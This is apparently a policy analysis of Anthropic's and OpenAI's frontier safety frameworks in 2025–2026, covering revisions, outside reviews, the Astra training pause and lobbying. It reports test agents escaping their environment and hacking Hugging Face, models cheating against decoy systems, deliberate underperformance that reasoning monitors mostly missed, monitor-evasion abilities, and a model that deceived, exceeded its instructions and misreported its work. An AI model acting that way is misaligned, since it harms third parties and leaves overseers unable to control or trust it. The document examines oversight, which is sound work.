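In version 3, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections, but the harder measures became recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could automate research, for example, every frontier developer should be able to argue convincingly that even state-backed thieves and malicious employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on everyone at the company, including the chief executive. Anthropic said it would campaign for these standards but could not commit to meeting them alone.

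Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not keep up. Under the new policy it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and the related duty to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from such models to an acceptable level.

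Some promises to delay survived, but only for models that reach the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with comparable models can make that argument, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match their safety. This is close to Campos's 2023 proposal to follow strict rules if everyone else does, but without the enforcement that Campos wanted. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Karnofsky considered both the benefits and the drawbacks of these clauses fairly small.

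The day-to-day pressure is supposed to come from a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. They include unconventional security research, central records of all critical AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, and an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic has to disclose any it misses, and it says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to be motivation enough, since in his view they provided most of the motivation under the old policy too. That may be true of goals that cost moderate sums, but embarrassment is a weak reason to give up a major release.

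The third element is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers released models and some that Anthropic uses only internally, estimates how much danger remains after safeguards, and explains why the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

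Anthropic could publish risk reports without dropping its pause commitment. It had issued one on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report together with a review by METR. Karnofsky conceded that Risk Reports conflicted less with the old policy than the Roadmap did, but thought people would write them more honestly if an unwelcome conclusion did not require the company to pause.

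The August 2026 edition provides some support for this. The topics Mowshowitz picks out in *Anthropic Risk Report* include an episode in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources, and a production training run in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour. A company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left these out.

### Four revisions in five months

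Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026 and did not restore the pause commitment. In version 3.1, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even where its remaining promises did not require a pause, and called this mostly a clarification. The addition constrains Anthropic little, because a promise to consider something is hard to break.

Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model would have crossed it by significantly helping an expert-backed team. Now it has to substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. The new test sounds harder to meet, but the threshold now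 covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, while the earlier text required far greater damage.

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the threshold for AI that automates AI research. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. By version 3.4, on 8 July, it was crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to accelerate further. Anthropic explained that steady or slowing progress would not count under the second test, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. This is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could take over much of the company's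 research without crossing it if other things were slowing progress.

The same revision required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public report. But it lowered the requirement for sharing the complete version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic has to obtain an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report both covers models over the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. It began obtaining reviews voluntarily before it was required to. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in the first Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

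In the second report, *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The first of the eight main claims in its argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much serious harm unnoticed. Later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

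Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

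Anthropic will no longer be able to offer this kind of reassurance as it makes its models more capable. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if a model became too capable for the company's safeguards, whereas version 3 calls for a Risk Report describing greater risk and lets Anthropic decide what to do next.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any part of their text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more access for its next review, including extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they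 had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D. Under version 2, as Karnofsky understood it, declaring that a model had crossed the top threshold for automated R&D would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. Under version 3.4, the main consequences are a stricter list of internal measures and, where the public report is heavily redacted, a compulsory external review.

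Although METR had more access, outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind its conclusions about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say that redactions had occurred.

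## OpenAI's framework, the 2026 training pause and the cancelled release

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, having never announced a pause. OpenAI's framework still provided for a halt, and that August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety. Within six weeks of the disclosure, OpenAI released the model that had caused much of the concern and cancelled that model's successor.

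This episode is one of the most direct tests of whether a framework can change a costly decision. The test is imperfect because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, which gave OpenAI reasons to slow down that were unrelated to its framework.

### What OpenAI had to do at "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

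| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
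| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

When a model is rated High, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development. If the rating is for biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

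At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. For all three categories, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt therefore ends when OpenAI has written its own standard. The 2025 text gives examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

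The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they choose, appoints the group and makes the final decision, and may act without the group. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### How the 2025 version differs from the 2023 version

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for safeguards. The sharper focus meant that OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new set of "research categories", which it studies but does not test every major model for.

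The change on persuasion caused the most argument. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under the 2023 framework, a model would have reached Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI now argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions, and it left the matter to its usage rules. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for wider solutions did not excuse the company from doing its own part.

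OpenAI also split up the 2023 version's category for model autonomy, a less noticed change that mattered more in 2026. It kept tracking self-improvement, but made the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction a research category. OpenAI still had to report on safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High or Critical in another category, but it no longer had a threshold for the kind of independence that its agents showed in July 2026.

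Some changes were improvements. OpenAI had previously judged safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, a method it now called flawed. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on these tests even if a determined attacker could get round the refusals. The 2025 version requires a separate assessment of each safeguard. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, called the High standard very vague because OpenAI did not explain how much assurance would be enough.

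The 2025 version also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

This is stricter than the clause Anthropic had at the time, which could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. But the conditions become easier to meet as rivals become more careless. If a dangerous model is already available with no protection, a second one adds less risk, and almost any safeguard is stronger than none. OpenAI can also reach the same result without announcing that rivals' models affected its decision, because its advisory group considers the risk from those models when it decides whether safeguards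 are sufficient.

### How much of the framework is binding

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed which actions OpenAI's framework requires and which it leaves optional. Their method, which comes from the study of how objects make some actions easier than others, classifies whether a text demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action. They applied it to the framework's provisions for the chief executive, the advisory group and the board committee. To see which dangers the framework covered, they compared it with a list of 24 types of AI risk that researchers had compiled from academic literature and research reports.

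They concluded that OpenAI's framework requests some testing for three of the 24 types and some research on another three. For the other 18, it allows testing but does not request it. They found no demands. The framework requests that the advisory group recommend safeguards that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The only outright refusal in their tables is that the advisory group cannot block the chief executive's decision to bypass it.

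Some of these criticisms are weaker than they sound. Coggins and colleagues say the framework makes no demands partly because it is only a PDF file, which would be equally true of any company's voluntary policy. They also infer that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous abilities from its removal of that label in 2025. But OpenAI had already released its o1 model with medium ratings under the earlier version, so the removal probably changed little. And they doubted the board committee's independence because Sam Altman, the chief executive, helped lead it. He joined the committee when OpenAI formed it in 2024, but left that September.

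The finding about the chief executive's power is more important, especially now that California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. That rule can turn a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, but it adds little where the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive.

### From the July attack to the August pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Other AI executives demanded details, and OpenAI promised in a statement to Fortune (2026) that it would produce a technical report after a review overseen by the board's safety committee.

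OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later said that the safeguards it then used for customers would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI had protected its public products better than its own experiments. Its framework did require safeguards against misbehaviour for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment.

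Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that outside experts thought the attack showed OpenAI's models had already reached Critical. Their case was reasonable, because a model can qualify as Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not give that rating to the models involved, but a few weeks later it gave it to a different model, Astra, which it said had played no part in the attack.

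On the night of 6 August, after several days of strong results, OpenAI's assessors first concluded that they could not rule out that Astra was at Critical in cybersecurity. The company published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI was open about its intention to release the model eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

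On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a larger slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, with no restart date. Many other experiments with Astra also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Altman called it "a good time to slow down", and Mia Glaese, a safety lead, said the company was very far from running normally again.

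### How OpenAI released a model it had rated Critical

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating.

The framework allows this, because a Critical rating does not prohibit release. It prohibits further development only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company can then go ahead if it judges that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In August, OpenAI could also argue that the full halt did not yet apply, since it had not confirmed the rating. It paused only the work that fell short of the new security requirements, which fits a separate passage calling for extra safeguards when a model is forecast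 to reach Critical.

OpenAI distinguished the risk that criminals would use Astra to attack computer systems from the risk that Astra would attack them without being asked. To reduce the first risk, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to trick it, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, refused 59%. OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

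OpenAI relied on better-behaved models and on monitors that can stop unauthorised activity to guard against the second danger. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, it gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby decoy systems. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives evidence that the monitors may fail when they are most needed. Part of the monitoring involves reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately bad answers, but nearly all of Sol's. If Astra chose to underperform secretly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In its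 tests, the UK institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring.

OpenAI replied in *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement published with the model, that the worst results came mostly from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors. The company added that without that instruction, Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. This is a fair point about what Astra tends to do, but it is less reassuring about tests of what Astra can do, because those tests assume that the model is trying. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to add that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings.

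The safeguards were probably much better than those for any earlier OpenAI model. But OpenAI had expected to update its framework before reaching Critical and did not. *Path to Astra* described what OpenAI considered sufficient protection, but by then OpenAI already had a finished model it wanted to release. The post reports how often Astra refused and cheated, but doesn't explain what results would have been bad enough to prevent the release.

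Karnofsky worried that Anthropic's old pause commitment put pressure on assessors to find that a model had not crossed a threshold. OpenAI's assessors had less reason to avoid a Critical rating, since it led to delay and expense but left a clear path to release. Companies may find it easier to admit danger when the consequences are milder, an argument Anthropic also made for weaker commitments, but the rating then restrains them less.

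The system card also rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. The self-improvement rating had little practical effect, because a High rating there would have required only security controls that Astra already needed for its other ratings.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the release, and the company confirmed it the same day.

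Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authority and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

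Neither deception nor disobedience is a tracked category with its own threshold in the framework. The framework could still have contributed to the decision indirectly. It requires safeguards against misalignment for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and one way to show that they are adequate is to show that the model rarely deceives people and reliably follows instructions. This would have been harder to show for GPT-6.1. But the reported explanations refer to a general bar for safety, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was applying its written policy or deciding case by case.

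### A disputed team and an unfinished rewrite

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a planned share listing, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. On 18 August, the day it disclosed the training pause, OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. A spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Jain.

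Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate subjects, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. The formal procedure was the same either way, because the framework assigns model review to the Safety Advisory Group. But specialists spread across other teams may find it harder to resist a release than a single group would, especially if their teammates are working to release the model.

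The framework also lets any employee report a possible violation and commits OpenAI to investigate. In its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI did not say whether staff had used this procedure before the July attack. Without that information, it is hard to know whether OpenAI missed the danger or noticed it and carried on.

In August the company also announced it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the document dated from 2023, before models approached its Critical thresholds. OpenAI wanted the rules to cover training as well as release, and planned to involve outside organisations. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards during research, internal use and public release. The new document does not appear to have replaced the 2025 framework by early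 December. If it had not, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra under a framework it had already called too narrow.

### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Its best published figure is that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The Next Web described this as a fifth of the machine, which is too high because the figure applies only to the computing used to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that does not include the cost of the pause.

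Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Most of the paused work whose fate is known eventually resumed:

| Work | What OpenAI did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks | Continued at a smaller scale under stricter controls |
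| Largest planned training run | Put it on hold | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra experiments below the new security bar | Paused them from 7 August | Many still paused on 18 August, with safety research first in line to resume |
| Smaller experimental runs | Held some back | Some still on hold on 1 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled the release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

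OpenAI still planned to use GPT-6.1's base model for further research, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a brief summary of the Wall Street Journal's report.

OpenAI's posts give no original release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the safety work delayed it. It was probably delayed by weeks, since OpenAI released the model within a month of its first warning and released two more GPT-6 models later in September. The cancellation may have added about another month, judging by the gap between the planned October release and GPT-6.2. These delays are real sacrifices in a close race, but they are far shorter than the pause of perhaps years that Anthropic's leaders had feared under their old policy.

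Some of the restricted abilities also had commercial value. On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, and four days later it introduced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads.

### Why OpenAI made these decisions

The attack is the best explanation for the two-week training pause. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure, although it told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A company whose agents can escape from its test environment has good reason to stop training and fix the problem, and OpenAI would probably have done so without a framework.

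The framework explains more of what happened on 7 August. Astra had not attacked anyone, but OpenAI had new test results and a written threshold to compare them with, and it paused some work within a day. It also acted before it was certain, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. Embarrassment over July may have made the assessors more cautious, so the framework is not the full explanation. Still, without a threshold written in advance, OpenAI could more easily have described the same results as impressive progress and carried on.

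California's law makes legal exposure hard to separate from the written commitment, but its maximum fine would hardly worry OpenAI. Liability for a second attack might have worried it more. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on hacking by AI was unclear and that guilt depended on knowingly hacking a website. OpenAI could plausibly deny having intended the July attack, but it would have found it harder to claim that a second one was a surprise. California sued over the July attack in November, after these decisions, so only the possibility of a lawsuit could have influenced them.

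Public pressure probably affected how OpenAI presented the pause more than whether it paused. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause after it had ended, and described it as "pacing", the word prominent safety experts had used in a public letter calling for a coordinated slowdown. Hutchins thought OpenAI had treated even its disclosure of the attack as publicity. The Critical rating could also serve as publicity, since it signalled to customers that Astra was exceptionally capable and to everyone else that OpenAI took the danger seriously.

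There is little evidence that the planned share listing affected any particular decision, except that the company reportedly cited it to explain the changes to the preparedness team. Investors would dislike a long delay, but they would also dislike lawsuits and agents that attack other companies, so the listing could explain either pausing or continuing. It fits the quick release of Astra, but OpenAI would have wanted to sell its best model anyway.

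The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is the decision that the framework explains least. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) placed it amid calls within the industry to slow down, but OpenAI confirmed it only after a newspaper had reported it, which suggests that the company was not seeking credit. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since customers would not want to delegate work to an agent that ignores its instructions and misreports what it has done. Because GPT-6 Astra was already available, OpenAI still had a leading model to sell.

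Under the same framework, OpenAI released Astra, which was more able to hide its reasoning, because it behaved better than Sol, and cancelled GPT-6.1 because it behaved worse than Astra on two tests. Comparison with the previous model seems to have mattered at least as much as any fixed standard. Such a rule stops a company from releasing models that behave worse and worse, and in September it led OpenAI to give up a product. But if each model is more capable than the last and only slightly better behaved, the company can keep passing its own test while the danger grows.

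## Lobbying and public statements

A company can also use its voluntary commitments to argue against a law, by telling legislators that the industry has already promised what the law would require. This would be the plainest form of preemption by self-regulation. The companies' letters to lawmakers include several examples from 2024 and 2025, but they also include the opposite argument, that a company's own framework is a reason to pass a law. By September 2026 OpenAI was telling Congress that voluntary commitments were not enough.

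| Proposal | Company's position | Use of voluntary measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2022–23) | OpenAI opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Described its own safety practices | Lawmakers dropped the blanket label |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI opposed it | Listed the White House commitments among existing federal efforts | Vetoed |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic sought amendments, then leaned in favour | Offered its RSP as a model, with the contents left to companies | Vetoed |
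| White House AI plan (March 2025) | OpenAI wanted relief from state laws | Offered a voluntary partnership in exchange | Senate rejected a related ban on state AI laws |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | OpenAI wanted other agreements to count as compliance | Cited the agreements it had joined | Signed into law |
| SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it | Said it would formalise existing practice | Signed into law |
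| FRONTIER Act (2026) | OpenAI backed parts of it | Said voluntary commitments were not enough | Before the House in mid-September |

### Europe's AI Act

OpenAI did much of its lobbying on the EU's AI Act before there were any White House or Seoul commitments to cite. In a paper it gave European officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a category that carries heavy legal duties. The paper, which Time magazine published in June 2023, also described the company's safety practices. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Time that OpenAI was basically asking to be trusted to regulate itself. The draft that the European Parliament approved that month put a smaller set of duties on the makers of models like GPT-3. OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but so did other companies that had lobbied for similar changes.

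### The letters on SB 1047

SB 1047 is a better test, because it would have turned something like the voluntary frameworks into law. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to adopt plans for preventing catastrophes. Under the original text, the state could have sued them over inadequate plans before any harm occurred.

Trade associations cited the voluntary commitments most openly in opposing California's SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote "No" on SB 1047* (2024), a leaflet for Assembly members, argued for a national approach and said many members had signed the White House commitments for that reason. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) published a coalition's letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The coalition cited its members' support for the White House commitments and said it would support "something similar"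 in California the following year. Meta and Google, both signatories of the White House and Seoul commitments, warned lawmakers about lost innovation. Google thought the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons and competition with China are national matters. It cited the White House commitments, an executive order and several bills in Congress as evidence that the federal government was already acting. OpenAI did not mention its own Preparedness Framework. It praised the commitments for having "reinforced our existing practices", which also suggests that they had not required the company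 to change much.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons, but barely objected to the requirements the bill would have placed on developers.

It would have been awkward for OpenAI to call the bill's duties unreasonable. Two former employees pointed out in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) that developers had already largely agreed to them at the White House and in Seoul. The two wrote that the bill differed mainly in forcing companies to show that they were keeping their promises and holding them accountable if they were not. They also dismissed warnings that developers would leave the state, since OpenAI had given the same warning about Europe and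 stayed. A company's pledge therefore also gives its opponents an argument, though in this case they lost.

Anthropic used its safety framework, the RSP, to argue for how California should regulate AI developers. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it had applied the RSP to two product launches and found it effective and its burden reasonable. It wanted the state to require every large developer to publish such a plan, but not to "prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under this proposal, the state could act before a disaster only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. After a disaster, a company would share liability if its poor plan had contributed.

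Anthropic had a fair reason to want flexibility. Applying the RSP for the first time had uncovered many ambiguities, and a state agency with no experience of building models might have written the wrong practices into law. But under the flexible law Anthropic wanted, companies would have decided for themselves how much restraint to accept. Anthropic could still have dropped its pause commitment in 2026, although a weaker plan might have increased its liability after a catastrophe.

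Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. In August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. The letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unusually direct about the weakness of voluntary plans. Amodei wrote that nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about their plans or test results, and that with transparency alone, a company with a weak plan would face only public disapproval. He wanted stronger incentives, such as liability.

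Newsom vetoed the bill and then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). His main objection in the veto message was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. So although the companies that opposed the bill won, the voluntary commitments may have had little to do with the veto.

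### A voluntary partnership in place of state laws

According to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), by March 2025 the leading companies had gone from begging for regulation to promoting policies for growth and beating China. That month Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, sent the company's ideas to the White House, which was collecting them for an AI plan.

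Lehane (2025) proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would get information about risks and new abilities, and could test models on secure premises. In exchange, companies would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. Participants would also have an easier path to government contracts and protection from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

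OpenAI's proposal is the clearest case of a company offering voluntary cooperation as a substitute for law. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, a firm restrains itself enough that its opponents no longer find it worthwhile to campaign. OpenAI instead openly proposed a trade, and wanted federal preemption to make it permanent. The government would have gained access to unreleased models, which it had no general power to demand. But a company could have stopped cooperating later, and the states would still have needed Congress to restore their powers.

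Lehane acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the provision. Amodei had argued publicly against the ban.

OpenAI tried a narrower version in California while SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, was before the legislature. Its letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had just committed itself to both. The Code helps companies comply with a binding law, but no law required the CAISI agreement. OpenAI also did not suggest that a company should have to prove it was keeping the agreement. When OpenAI (2025)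 published the letter, it compared state AI laws to rules that might have held back improvements in transistors during the Space Race.

Anthropic also pointed to existing practice when it endorsed SB 53, arguing that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and his office promised in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that it would build public trust while continuing to spur innovation.

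SB 1047, which would have let the state sue over the quality of a safety plan, failed, while SB 53, which stayed closer to what companies were already doing, passed. This fits the pattern suggested by the experiments on environmental promises, in which voluntary programmes weakened support for laws that went well beyond them but could help laws that copied them. But these are only two bills, and the working group's recommendations or a year of faster AI progress could easily explain the different outcomes.

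### OpenAI's requests for binding rules

In its 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI praised the frontier safety laws of California and other states as a foundation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that much of the blueprint's force depended on details OpenAI had left open. The provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all relied on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI did not define. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop the missing tests later, with the companies it was supposed to assess.

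OpenAI asked for more regulation after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 22 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to monitoring during training and to strengthen its cybersecurity rules, according to the blogger Goryachev (2026). On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI wanted Congress to require independent assessments, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt notice to anyone whose security its models had breached. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this was close to the rules the EU had just agreed to cut back.

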